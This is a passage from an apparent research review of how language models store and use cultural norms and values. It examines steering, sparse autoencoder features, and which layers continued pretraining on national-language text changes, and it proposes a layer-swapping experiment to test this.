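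When a model could give the right advice from the country alone, blocking the false norm in all layers raised the share of answers matching that advice from 25.5 to 88.9 per cent in Llama and from 17.6 to 85.7 per cent in Gemma. Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm had overridden the models' knowledge without removing it. But a prompt can't change a model's weights, and blocking the norm in every layer is nearly the same as deleting it from the prompt. The experiment confirms that the false norm caused the wrong advice, but it doesn't show that the model had also retrieved the right norm while following the false one.

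The models read a norm from the prompt in their mid-depth layers, which doesn't establish where they store norms in their weights. They read true and false norms at the same depths, and they couldn't have retrieved the false Indonesian norm as a fact about Indonesia. These layers might handle any instruction about what to do. An equally long statement unrelated to culture, such as a board game rule, would test that. The restored answers also show that the models could still use their stored norms when the stated norm was blocked.

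So the result doesn't conflict with CULNIG, whose culture-general neurons in Gemma 3 12B are concentrated in earlier layers. CULNIG's experiments concern recall, mostly through MLPs, while blocking attention tests how information moves between tokens. To look for stored norms, one could mask the neurons that CULNIG found with NormAd, then ask the model for CultureLens advice, naming only the country.

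Learning more norms and learning when to distrust a stated norm seem to be separate skills. Training the models to give the documented advice when told only the country improved their advice by 4.5 to 11.8 points on countries used in training. But when the prompt contained a false norm, the share of their advice that matched the documented norm fell to between 4 and 15 per cent. Adding training examples that corrected false norms, along with examples containing values and true norms, raised that share to between 85 and 92 per cent, and to similar levels on countries not used in training.

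### Features that predict the answer but barely control it

Arif and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that predict whether a model will resist a false norm. They measured predictive accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer that resists the norm scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Qwen, from layer 34 onwards, a single feature reached 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the full internal state. The best single features in Llama and Gemma reached only 0.62 and 0.66.

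Qwen's feature is a good predictor, but changing it had little effect on how often the model resisted the false norm. With no intervention, 46.2 per cent of 200 answers resisted it. Switching the feature off did not change this figure, and switching it on raised it to 49.5 per cent. Tripling the feature's strength had no further effect. The interventions changed the wording of at least 83 per cent of the answers, so they did affect the output.

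The feature also doesn't detect false norms. When the stated norm was true, the feature was active on 65 per cent of answers that departed from the norm and 17 per cent of those that followed it, so it seems to track whether the model is about to depart from the prompt. Judged by its activity alone, it would have looked like a feature for cultural knowledge.

### Steering values

Dang and colleagues tried to change which values models act on. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers topics such as the importance of God, abortion and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and covers topics such as trust, homosexuality and signing petitions. In one of their 600 dilemmas, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose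 the policy. They compared the probabilities of the two answers, which avoids the neutral replies and refusals that direct survey questions often produce.

The steering vector for each scale was made from the same situations paired with opposite choices. Steering had the strongest effect at layers 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, and 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Steering at these layers works well for influencing a choice, but the models do not necessarily store values there.

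The effect sizes are distances between a model's position on the two scales and a country's position in the survey. These are the distances for India:

| Model | Original | "You are a person born in India" | Detailed profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |

Naming the country barely changed the models' choices, and brought them significantly closer to the survey in only one of 12 cases across four countries and three models. In CultureLens, by contrast, naming the country improved written advice by 15 to 23 points, though the models were larger.

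Steering worked much better, at least in Qwen and Gemma. This shows that a model can be moved towards a known target, but it isn't evidence that the models know Indian values. The vectors contain no information about India. That information came from the profile, which lists typical Indian survey answers, and from the steering strength, which the team chose to bring each model closest to India on a separate set of dilemmas.

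Steering a model along one scale also moved it along the other, by an average of 0.72 units per intended unit in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. Making a model more secular could therefore also change its choices about trust or petitions. Dang and colleagues point out that the scales also have a correlation of 0.47 across countries. If countries varied equally on both scales, a country one unit higher on the first would be about 0.47 units higher on the second, so the link is stronger in the models than in the survey data. The models may represent these values together, or the dilemmas for both scales may contrast a conservative choice with a liberal one.

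Steering alone also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, by 2.4 points in Llama, 2.7 in Qwen and 4.4 in Gemma. With a profile and a steering vector made for it, Gemma lost 7.8 points.

A more basic problem is that the distances compare models' choices in dilemmas with people's answers to survey questions. When 65 people in Vietnam responded to both, their survey answers significantly predicted their choices on only six of ten topics, including religion, authority and homosexuality. For trust, one of the six, the correlation was negative (−0.30), apparently the opposite of what the scale assumes. A model that matches a country's survey position may therefore still choose differently from people there. Those people's choices in the same dilemmas would be a better target.

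## Which layers continued pretraining changes

According to a common claim, adapting a model to a new language changes its outer layers and barely changes the middle ones. The three-stage account suggests this because it places language-specific processing near the input and output. If the claim is right, a developer who trains a foreign base model on Korean text gets a model that reads and writes Korean better but is otherwise much the same.

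Some of the early evidence came from short fine-tuning runs. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on instructions in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu or Japanese. The attention weights changed most in the first and last couple of layers, and the MLP weights changed only in the last few. They also trained a copy on English maths problems and replaced its outer layers with those of a copy trained in one of the four languages. The combined models beat both originals on maths questions in the four languages.

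Each run used only 30,000 to 40,000 examples, whereas continued pretraining uses millions or billions of tokens. "No change" meant that no row of weights had changed by more than about 0.00002 on average. The team expected longer training to push the copies further apart.

### Three meanings of change

The simplest way to measure change is the distance between weights. If W is a weight matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix after training, then

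distance = ‖W′ − W‖ = √ Σ (w′ − w)²

where the sum runs over all entries. This measure favours large matrices. Suppose that every weight in a model changes by 0.001. A matrix with 4 million entries then moves by 2, and an embedding matrix (which holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary) with 400 million entries moves by 20. Dividing by ‖W‖ or averaging over entries avoids the problem.

A large weight change also doesn't show what the model has learned. *CoCo-CoLa* (2025) compared weight changes after fine-tuning Llama 3 models on the same data in several languages. In the Llama-3.2 models, some MLPs changed substantially for every language except English, which suggests those changes were related to language. The larger changes in Llama-3.1-8B may have come from learning the task, because that model started with unexpectedly low accuracy in all languages.

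A second approach is to run the same texts through both models and compare their internal states. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a standard tool for this. Let X contain the base model's vectors at one layer, with a row for each text, and let Y contain the trained model's vectors at the same layer. After subtracting the average from each column,

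CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

A CKA value of 1 means that the two models arrange the texts in the same way relative to one another, though the vectors may differ. For example, if the base model gives three texts the vectors (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0), and the trained model gives them (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), CKA is 1. But a neuron in the next layer that uses only the first entry would get zero for all three texts in the trained model.

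Changes in internal states also build up across layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change in layer 3 carries over into every later layer, including layers whose own weights haven't changed. This makes it hard to interpret results such as those of *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which compared four models before and after fine-tuning on various tasks. CKA was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers, at about 0.7 to 0.9. The weights of those layers may have changed the most, or the low CKA may just reflect changes carried over from earlier layers. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) used a related measure on translation models and found that the middle layers changed most, with average similarity lowest at layer 12 (0.91). Models fine-tuned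 on more languages differed more from the base model.

Third, change can mean an effect on behaviour. Researchers test for this by restoring some of a trained model's layers to their base weights and seeing what the model gains or loses. They can also freeze the layers, holding their weights fixed throughout training, but this tests something slightly different because the other layers can learn to compensate.

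The size of a weight change poorly predicts its effect on behaviour. Bandarkar and colleagues tried to keep only the largest weight changes in their maths models, but preserving the improvement required keeping changes to more than 70 to 80 per cent of the parameters, which means that many small changes mattered together. Yet they could undo every change in the first five and last two layers without hurting performance.

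### Restoring layers after training on 32 languages

Ahuja and Blevins used restoration to find out why gemma-3-4b got better at predicting text but worse at reading comprehension when they trained it on 32 languages together. They divided its 34 layers into the first 9, the middle 19 and the last 6, and set the weights of one group at a time to a mixture of the old and new values:

θ(α) = θ(base) + α [θ(trained) − θ(base)]

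If a weight was 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 after training, α = 0.25 gives 0.22, and α = 0 restores the base value. All other layers kept their trained weights.

Fully restoring the middle group recovered 7.7 of the nearly 10 percentage points of comprehension accuracy lost in training. Accuracy was lower the more of the training the middle layers kept. The team then restored six layers at a time. The table shows the effect in percentage points of comprehension accuracy and in points of ChrF, a translation score from 0 to 100 based on how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference.

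| Layers restored | Comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Continued pretraining did change the middle layers, and the changes to layers 10 to 15 alone account for about three-fifths of the lost comprehension. Restoring these six layers raised average perplexity only from 7.20 to 7.55, compared with 10.19 for the base model, so the model kept 88 per cent of its improvement in predicting text.

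The effects of different layers don't simply add up, however. Layers 27–32 and 28–33 have five layers in common, but restoring the first set did more than twice as much damage. Much of that damage may arise because layer 33 keeps its trained weights but receives input from restored layers, a combination that never occurred in training. Similarly, restoring all 19 middle layers improved translation into English in every language family, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, while restoring only layers 10 to 15 lowered it by 2.9 to 11.0 points on a smaller set of languages.

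The 18.5-point loss is also weaker evidence about language than it seems. Restoring layers 27 to 32 lowered scores by an average of 23.5 points for translation into English and 13.5 points for translation out of it, although one would expect the last layers to matter most for writing the newly trained languages. The base model's translation scores are also suspiciously low. It answered 74 per cent of the Danish comprehension questions correctly but scored only 21.9 for translating Danish into English, against 64.6 after training. Ahuja and Blevins mention that the default test settings could cut off the base model's output before any translation appeared, and they changed the scoring to deal with this. The base model may still have had trouble producing an answer in the expected form, in which case part of what the late layers learned was how to respond to the test.

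Another of their models, a version trained only on Austronesian languages, supports this reading. In one run, it returned nothing for 39 per cent of translations. Restoring its layers 27 to 32 reduced that to 7 per cent and raised the score from 29.7 to 40.3, so here the late-layer changes had made translation worse.

### Gentler training and frozen layers

Comprehension barely fell when Ahuja and Blevins trained five separate models, each on a single language family. These models averaged 69.6 per cent, compared with 69.9 for the base model and 60.2 for the model trained on all the families. The joint run also had a learning rate two and a half times as high and up to three times as many training steps. Either could have caused the difference, so these results don't show that mixing many languages damages the middle layers.

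Including English in the training data can also have a large effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on a new language with and without English text. Without English, the weights were 7 times as far from the base model's after 100 steps as they were with English, and 15 times as far after 1,000. They moved more in the first 10 steps than the weights trained with English did in the whole run. A general claim about which layers language adaptation changes would have to hold across such differences in training, and no one has shown that it does.

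Freezing gives the claim some support. When Ahuja and Blevins froze layers 10 to 15 in the single-family runs, average perplexity still fell from 10.19 to 7.56, compared with 7.30 when every layer could change:

(10.19 − 7.56) / (10.19 − 7.30) = 0.91

The models with these layers frozen achieved 91 per cent of the improvement, and their comprehension rose to 71.1 per cent, slightly above the base model's. They could train for somewhat more steps than the unfrozen models, which may have slightly inflated their results.

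This shows that a model can learn to predict text in a new language while six of its middle layers are frozen, though the other 13 layers in the middle group were still trained. It doesn't show that the six layers would stay the same if they were trained too. Freezing didn't always help. In a separate experiment, freezing layers 5 to 10 lowered the average translation score from 44.1 to 43.1, and the Romance model's score fell by more than 5 points.

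### Training only the outer layers

Several teams have built the claim into their training methods. The most radical method is ELO, which Yoo, Choi and colleagues (*ELO*, 2026) tested on Korean and Japanese. They remove a model's first and last layers, join them into a two-layer model, train it on nine parts target-language text to one part English, and then put the layers back. With Llama 3.1 8B and 10 gigabytes of Korean text, the whole procedure took 3.5 hours, compared with 19.8 hours for ordinary continued pretraining.

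The table compares the official chat versions of three models with versions trained on Korean. KoBEST tests language understanding. LogicKor has 42 prompts, and GPT-4 scores the written answers out of 10.

| Model | KoBEST: official | All layers | ELO | LogicKor: official | All layers | ELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 6.03 | 7.31 | 7.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.0 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 4.49 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
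| Qwen2 7B | 60.2 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 6.90 | 6.95 | 7.22 |

ELO did better on written answers than on understanding. In Llama, it achieved less than half the KoBEST improvement of training all layers. On Japanese written answers, it scored the same as training all layers in Mistral and slightly higher in Llama.

These results are weaker evidence about the middle layers than they appear, because ELO changes those layers too. After putting the two layers back, the team trained the entire model on one gigabyte of text. Without this step, Llama's LogicKor score was only 4.5, below the official version's. The team also trained all the Korean versions on 31,000 examples of instructions and answers. In the older Llama 3 8B, such examples alone raised the LogicKor score from 2.32 to 5.86, and adding ELO with 10 gigabytes of text raised it only to 6.18.

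The team's comparison of different layers has a similar weakness. The two-layer model scored 5.00 when it used layers 8 and 24 instead of the first and last. But layer 24 then has to feed the output matrix directly, which normally only the last layer does. The low score may reflect this rather than the value of training the middle layers on Korean.

Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a method called LayRA that really does keep the middle fixed. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

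W′ = W + (a/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and the constant a sets the strength of the correction. With the team's choice of r = 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs only 65,536 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. LayRA applies these corrections to the first 10 and last 2 layers and also trains the embedding and output matrices.

The team continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on Swahili, Urdu or Galician, using about 1.2 billion tokens for each language. The table shows accuracy after training on Swahili, measured on a commonsense test where random guessing would score 50%.

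| Training | Swahili | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| All weights | 66.8 | 72.0 | 57.4 |
| First and last layers in full | 66.0 | 83.0 | 60.2 |
| LoRA in all layers | 66.2 | 88.0 | 70.6 |
| LayRA | 64.6 | 87.0 | 69.6 |

LayRA improved Swahili four-fifths as much as training all the weights did, and lost no accuracy in English. But applying LoRA to every layer improved Swahili more and preserved the other two languages slightly better. So on this test, keeping the corrections low-rank seems to have preserved the model's English, with no added benefit from protecting the middle layers. LayRA did better in many of the other comparisons, usually by a small margin. Owodunni and Kumar conclude that it offers the best balance overall but learns the least.

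In the third row of the table, 30 of the 32 layers kept their base weights, yet Spanish accuracy fell by 21 points. Presumably the middle layers worked less well with input from the trained embeddings and first layer, or the trained last layer worked less well with the middle layers' output. A model can therefore lose abilities that depend on its middle layers even when training leaves those layers' weights unchanged.

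The "outer" layers can also extend well into a model. LayRA's first ten layers reach almost a third of the way into Llama, about the same relative depth as the layers where CULNIG found nearly half of the culture-general neurons in Gemma 3 12B. Continued pretraining that skips the middle layers can still change layers that matter for culture.

In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) adapted LayRA to Hassaniya, the variety of Arabic that most Mauritanians speak. The base model was Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers. In the first stage, Ahmed trained the model twice on a 20.9-million-token corpus, changing only layers 0 to 9, 40 and 41. The gate matrices (W₁ in the MLP formula) stayed frozen even in those layers, so this stage could change a neuron's activation only by changing its input.

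Ahmed then added 70 per cent of the resulting weight change to the chat version of Gemma, and trained all 42 layers, including the gates, on 46,532 conversations. The finished model translated better than the chat version, scoring 12.6 out of 100 from English into Hassaniya, up from 8.8, and 29.5 in the other direction, up from 21.9. It also found more errors in Hassaniya translations, but it marked 47 per cent of the average translation as wrong, while native speakers marked 20 per cent. It kept 91 to 96 per cent of the chat version's accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but its coding score fell from 88.4 to 74.4.

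All these figures are for the finished model, after a second stage that could change every layer, so they can't show how much of the Hassaniya came from the 12 outer layers. The conversations in that stage also included most of the direct teaching about Mauritanian proverbs, poetry and customs, so the middle layers could change while the model was trained on that material.

### National models and their bases

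The best test of the claim would be a layer-by-layer comparison between a national model in actual use and the model it came from. Published comparisons are hard to find. Swallow, a family of Japanese models built on Llama 2, would be a good candidate. According to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024), its developers enlarged the vocabulary and continued pretraining on mostly Japanese text, but kept the number and size of the layers, so anyone with both sets of weights could subtract one from the other. The developers compared Swallow with other models on six types of task in Japanese and English, but the scores don't show which layers the training changed.

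The closest published comparison is of a research model, in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), which measured how far the weights in each of 435 components moved during continued pretraining on Tibetan. The embedding and output matrices moved furthest, followed by MLP gate matrices in layers 21 to 23, which the paper describes as mid-to-late. The large changes in the embedding and output matrices fit the claim about outer layers, but these two matrices are usually the largest in a model and would tend to lead any ranking by raw distance. The changes in the gate matrices fit less well, because the claim doesn't predict large changes in them before the last few layers.

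The paper also reports that later instruction fine-tuning changed the same components in almost the same proportions, with a correlation of about 1.0. It concludes that fine-tuning mainly refined what the model had already learned. But the correlation compares only how far each component moved, not the direction. If large matrices move further in any training run, the two sets of distances will be highly correlated even if the second run taught the model something different.

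Continued pretraining can change the middle layers substantially. In gemma-3-4b, changes to these layers caused most of the model's loss of comprehension. The middle weights stayed fixed in LayRA and in the first stage of Enemray because the developers froze them, and they changed little in the short fine-tuning runs that helped start the idea that continued pretraining barely touches them. For an existing national model, restoring the base model's layers a few at a time would show whether changes to the middle layers affected its performance. This test needs no further training, only the weights of both models and a set of questions they answer differently.

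## Whether national continued pretraining changes cultural content

If continued pretraining left a model's middle layers alone, one might expect a model trained further on Korean text to know no more about Korea than its base did. That argument has three premises:

1. Cultural content sits in a model's middle layers.
2. Continued pretraining leaves those layers alone.
3. A model whose middle layers stay the same keeps the same cultural content.

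Yamamoto and colleagues found neurons that a model needs to answer cultural questions, and in Gemma 3 12B many of them are in the first third of the layers. Namazifard and Galke instead place culture neurons mostly in the upper layers. If Namazifard and Galke are right, training that changes the outer layers would also change cultural content.

Continued pretraining can make consequential changes to a model's middle layers, as Ahuja and Blevins found. Developers can prevent this by freezing those layers, but other layers may matter more for cultural content. Recipes such as Ahmed's still train early layers, which may include some of those richest in culture-general neurons.

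The third premise fails in two ways. Frozen layers can work less well when the layers before them change, as the loss of Spanish accuracy reported by Owodunni and Kumar suggests. Training can also store new facts in any layer that isn't frozen, regardless of where the base model stored its old ones. The argument therefore doesn't settle the question, and we need evidence from actual models.

### Fine-tuning the culture-rich modules

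The closest experiment to national continued pretraining used no national text. Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned gemma-3-12b-it on QNLI or MRPC, the two tests of sentence meaning, and updated only about 10 per cent of the parameters. In one version, they trained the seven MLPs with the most culture-general neurons (layers 7 and 9 to 14). In the other, they trained modules with no culture-general neurons, which were the MLPs of layers 41 and 43 and attention modules mostly in the deeper layers. Each run lasted 600 steps of 16 examples, and they tested the model on BLEnD and CulturalBench every 200 steps.

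The outcome depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights:

| Learning rate | Cultural scores after training culture-rich modules | After training culture-free modules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| 0.00003 | Fall | Little change |
| 0.00005 | Fall early in training | Fall as training goes on |

At the middle learning rate, both versions improved at the task they were trained on, but only the first lost cultural knowledge. The team concludes that developers can protect cultural understanding by choosing which modules to train. This conclusion seems reasonable for this model and these tasks, within a fairly narrow range of learning rates.

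It is less clear whether the culture neurons themselves explain the difference. One version changed seven MLPs in a single stretch of the model, while the other changed two MLPs and many attention modules elsewhere. MLPs do much of a model's factual recall, so training those seven might damage any kind of knowledge. The published scores for the fine-tuned models cover the two cultural benchmarks and the two training tasks. A test such as CommonsenseQA would show whether general knowledge fell as well. Training seven MLPs at a different depth, where culture-general neurons are rarer, would also be a useful comparison.

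Even if the culture neurons are the explanation, the experiment only shows that unrelated training can damage cultural knowledge. Neither QNLI nor MRPC is designed to teach a model about Iran, so training on them was unlikely to raise the cultural scores. A Persian corpus does contain facts about Iran, and training on it would push the weights towards storing them, perhaps in the same seven MLPs. The layers that unrelated training damages most could then also benefit most from national text. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest a similar approach but leave it to future work. They propose teaching new cultural facts through the culture-rich MLPs while updating only the neurons there that are not already culture-general.

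### Local facts before and after training

Developers of national models tend to treat language and culture as a single goal. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), which describes the Slovene model GaMS3, calls continued pretraining necessary for understanding both. Testing whether it improves understanding of culture requires comparing the adapted model's scores on local knowledge with those of the model it was built from.

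The best published before-and-after results are for Japan. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compares four Japanese derivatives with their starting models. In the table below, three tests cover knowledge of Japan: the question-answering sets NIILCQA and JAQKET, and the Japanese-culture part of JMMLU, an exam-style test. The last column covers school maths problems translated from English. Each cell gives the starting model's score, then the derivative's.

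| Derivative | Starting model | NIILCQA | JMMLU (culture) | JAQKET | Maths in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.7 → 58.3 | 71.6 → 85.7 | 27.5 → 65.5 | 53.2 → 60.0 |
| bakeneko 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 35.4 → 32.3 | 84.3 → 83.5 | 48.4 → 51.2 | 82.4 → 84.0 |
| ABEJA 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.8 → 42.5 | 84.3 → 90.9 | 49.9 → 70.5 | 76.0 → 32.8 |
| ELYZA 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.8 → 36.2 | 84.3 → 87.3 | 49.9 → 61.7 | 76.0 → 69.2 |

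Three of the four models improved on every cultural test. Swallow gained 14 to 38 points on these tests, compared with 7 in maths and 7.5 on a translated general knowledge test. If the training had only made the model better at reading and writing Japanese, we would expect the gains to be more similar. ABEJA's cultural scores rose even though its maths score in Japanese collapsed. Its maths score in English rose, so the collapse may come from how it writes answers in Japanese. Either way, its cultural gain doesn't look like a by-product of better Japanese in general.

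These comparisons don't isolate continued pretraining, because the developers also tuned all four derivatives on instructions afterwards. Instruction tuning alone can change the scores. Qwen2.5-32B scored 35.4 on NIILCQA, while its official instruction-tuned version scored 26.8. Bakeneko, the one apparent failure, scored lower than the untuned Qwen on NIILCQA but 5.5 points higher than the tuned one.

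Takase and Honda also looked at how cultural scores grow with the computation spent on Japanese, which they measured as parameters multiplied by Japanese tokens. The trend was roughly

score ≈ a + b log(parameters × Japanese tokens)

so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Derivatives followed about the same trend as models trained from scratch on a lot of Japanese. That is some evidence that the training adds facts. If it mostly unlocked knowledge that the base had already picked up from English text, a little Japanese should go a long way, and the derivatives should lie well above the trend. But the fit is loose (R² = 0.57), and Takase and Honda had to estimate each model's share of Japanese training text from the languages it produces when it generates text at random.

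A Basque experiment does isolate continued pretraining. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* reports four multiple-choice tests in Basque for Llama 2 7B, with no instruction tuning:

| Training text | Trivia | Language proficiency | Public exams | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| Basque and English | 44.5 | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.1 |
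| Basque only | 34.1 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 44.8 | 30.1 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Random guessing | 26.6 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |

After continued pretraining on Basque and English text, the model's scores rose by 15 points on trivia, 5 to 6 on proficiency and exams, and less than 1 on reading. Better Basque probably doesn't explain the trivia gain, because the model could still barely answer reading questions. It more likely learned some of the facts, though a trivia quiz in Basque is not quite a test of Basque cultural knowledge.

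The last two training runs both used only Basque text, but one kept a running average of the weights during training and scored almost 11 points higher on trivia. The other run may well have learned many of the same facts but been unable to use them in a multiple-choice test. So a derivative that does no better than its base on local questions may still have learned something.

The gain from continued pretraining also depends on the base model and the corpus. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models on Québec French, with 30 million tokens per experiment. The benefit depended strongly on how well the model already handled Québec French. Training helped mainly with understanding regional expressions, not with grammar, and the register of the corpus determined which expressions the model picked up. Expressions are on the border between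 language and culture, so the choice of corpus matters for both. A corpus of parliamentary debates, for example, is unlikely to teach a model everyday speech.

*MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions written natively in several languages, also interprets its results for French-focused models as a sign that training on regional text adds cultural knowledge as well as fluency. This experiment is supplementary and covers fewer languages and smaller models than the paper's main comparison.

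### Gains that appear in only one language

All the Japanese and Basque cultural scores come from questions in the local language. A higher score could therefore mean either that the model learned new facts or that it can now recall, in that language, facts it already knew. Asking the same questions in English would help separate the two, and Zhang and colleagues did so for five adapted models: two Greek, one Polish, one Persian and one Arabic.

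Zhang and colleagues compared each of the five continued-pretrained models with the average of general-purpose models in the same language. On general questions, all five had a smaller disadvantage in the local language relative to English, by 0.25 to 0.52 log-odds. On questions about the local culture, all five did better in the local language than in English. The knowledge gap is the local language's advantage on cultural questions after adjusting for proficiency. It was 0.32 to 0.44 larger than average for the Greek and Polish models but 0.16 smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adaptation added cultural knowledge to the Greek and Polish models but mainly improved the language proficiency of the Persian and Arabic ones.

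The second half of that claim doesn't follow, because the knowledge gap compares two languages within one model and so misses anything the model learns in both. If training on Persian text raises a model's log-odds on questions about Iran by 0.5 in both Persian and English, its knowledge has grown but the gap is unchanged. The gap therefore doesn't capture new facts stored in a form all languages can use, which is presumably what a developer would want. The adapted models are also compared with other models rather than with their own base models, so some of the differences could have existed before the adaptation.

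### Norms and values

The results for India are much less encouraging. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indic models, such as Sarvam-M-24B and Nanda-10B, with six global ones, including the base models of some of the Indic models. It tested values with ten questions from the World Values Survey and 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and practices with the questions about India in CulturalBench and NormAd.

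The Indic models were no closer to Indian answers than the global models, and in some cases they were further away than their own base models. The average American respondent matched Indian values better than any Indic model did. Telling the models to answer as Indians made little difference. In a separate study, 115 Indian participants wrote short texts on topics such as their favourite festival, with suggestions from a model. The Indic model's suggestions Westernised or exoticised the writing much as the global model's did.

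These results and the Japanese ones don't support the conclusion that national text adds facts but not values. The Indic models had no advantage on CulturalBench either, and it tests facts about customs. The Japanese and Indic models also differ in country, base model and amount of training text.

The measurements of practices are also imprecise, because they use only 46 CulturalBench questions about India and 29 NormAd stories. If a model judges 60 per cent of the 29 stories correctly, the standard error is about 9 points, so a derivative could easily score a few points below its base by chance.

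Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially for pretraining. Instruction tuning could also be the cause. All 12 models were instruction-tuned, and this last stage of training may influence how a model answers an opinion question more than a large corpus of Hindi news does. Testing the Indic models before and after instruction tuning would distinguish between the two explanations.

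Surveys may also be a poor way to detect a change in values. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People's questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted which values they prioritized in a given situation, and people with different priorities could reach similar answers. A derivative model could therefore give better advice about a family dispute without any change in its survey scores, or its scores could change while its advice stayed the same.

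### A direct test

No published study seems to have located culture neurons in both a base model and a national model derived from it. The closest comparison is accidental. The original CAPE search and its replication covered the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, but the training between those versions was not national.

A proper test would continue pretraining two copies of one base model, one on text written by Koreans and the other on the same amount of text translated into Korean from English. Both copies should learn Korean, but only the first copy's text would contain much about Korea. Neither would get instruction tuning until the tests were over.

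The questions cover South Korea, another country and general knowledge, each in both Korean and English. Researchers use half of them to find culture neurons in every model with CULNIG, separately for each language, and the other half for testing. Because the derivatives start from the base's weights, neuron 500 in layer 13 of one model corresponds to neuron 500 in layer 13 of another, so researchers can directly measure the overlap between two models' culture neurons using Jaccard similarity.

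The overlap between the neurons CULNIG selects in the base model and in the derivative will be below 1 even if training changed nothing that matters, since CULNIG selects somewhat different neurons for different questions. Running it twice on the base model, with different questions, shows how much overlap to expect without further training. If the two base runs overlap by 0.50 and the base and derivative overlap by 0.47, training has hardly changed which neurons are selected. A high overlap doesn't prove that the cultural content is the same, though, because a neuron can be selected in both models but help with different facts in each.

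That is why the test also needs a swap. Let S(o, m) be the score on local questions for a model with outer layers from o and middle layers from m, where B is the base and D the derivative. The middle layers' share of the improvement is

middle = ½ { [S(D, D) − S(D, B)] + [S(B, D) − S(B, B)] }

and the outer layers' share is

outer = ½ { [S(D, D) − S(B, D)] + [S(D, B) − S(B, B)] }

Suppose the base model scores 40 and the derivative model scores 60. The derivative with the base's middle layers scores 45, and the base with the derivative's middle layers scores 52. Then the middle layers account for ½ (15 + 12) = 13.5 points of the improvement and the outer layers for ½ (8 + 5) = 6.5.

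Here are the results that three hypotheses predict:

| Hypothesis | Scores on local questions | Culture neurons | Derivative with base's middle layers | Base with derivative's middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content unchanged | Rise in Korean only, and no more than on general questions | Same as in the base | Keeps its gains | Gains nothing |
| Content added in the middle | Rise more than on general questions, perhaps in English too | New ones in the middle layers | Loses the extra gain | Gains part of it |
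| Only expression changed, in the upper layers | Written answers improve more than multiple-choice ones | Same in the middle, different in the upper layers | Keeps its gains | Gains nothing |

Swapping the middle layers gives the same result in the first and third rows, so researchers would have to swap the upper layers separately to distinguish them. If the third hypothesis is right, the derivative should then lose its extra gain on written local answers. A model could make such a gain without learning any new facts. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, models could pick out far more mythological names than they could produce.

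The Japanese and Basque scores fit the second row best, because local knowledge improved more than other abilities, but they provide no evidence about the layers. The new facts could be in the early layers, which contain many of CULNIG's neurons. None of the three hypotheses allows for this. So it would be better to swap a few layers at a time across the whole model than to decide in advance where the middle is.

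Swapping can also break a model, since layers from different models were not trained together. The general questions help detect this. If a swap lowers the score on Korean questions about chemistry as much as on Korean questions about Korean weddings, it has damaged the model's use of Korean and reveals little about culture. If the second derivative, trained on translated text, shows the same gains and the same new neurons, they don't come from Korean content.

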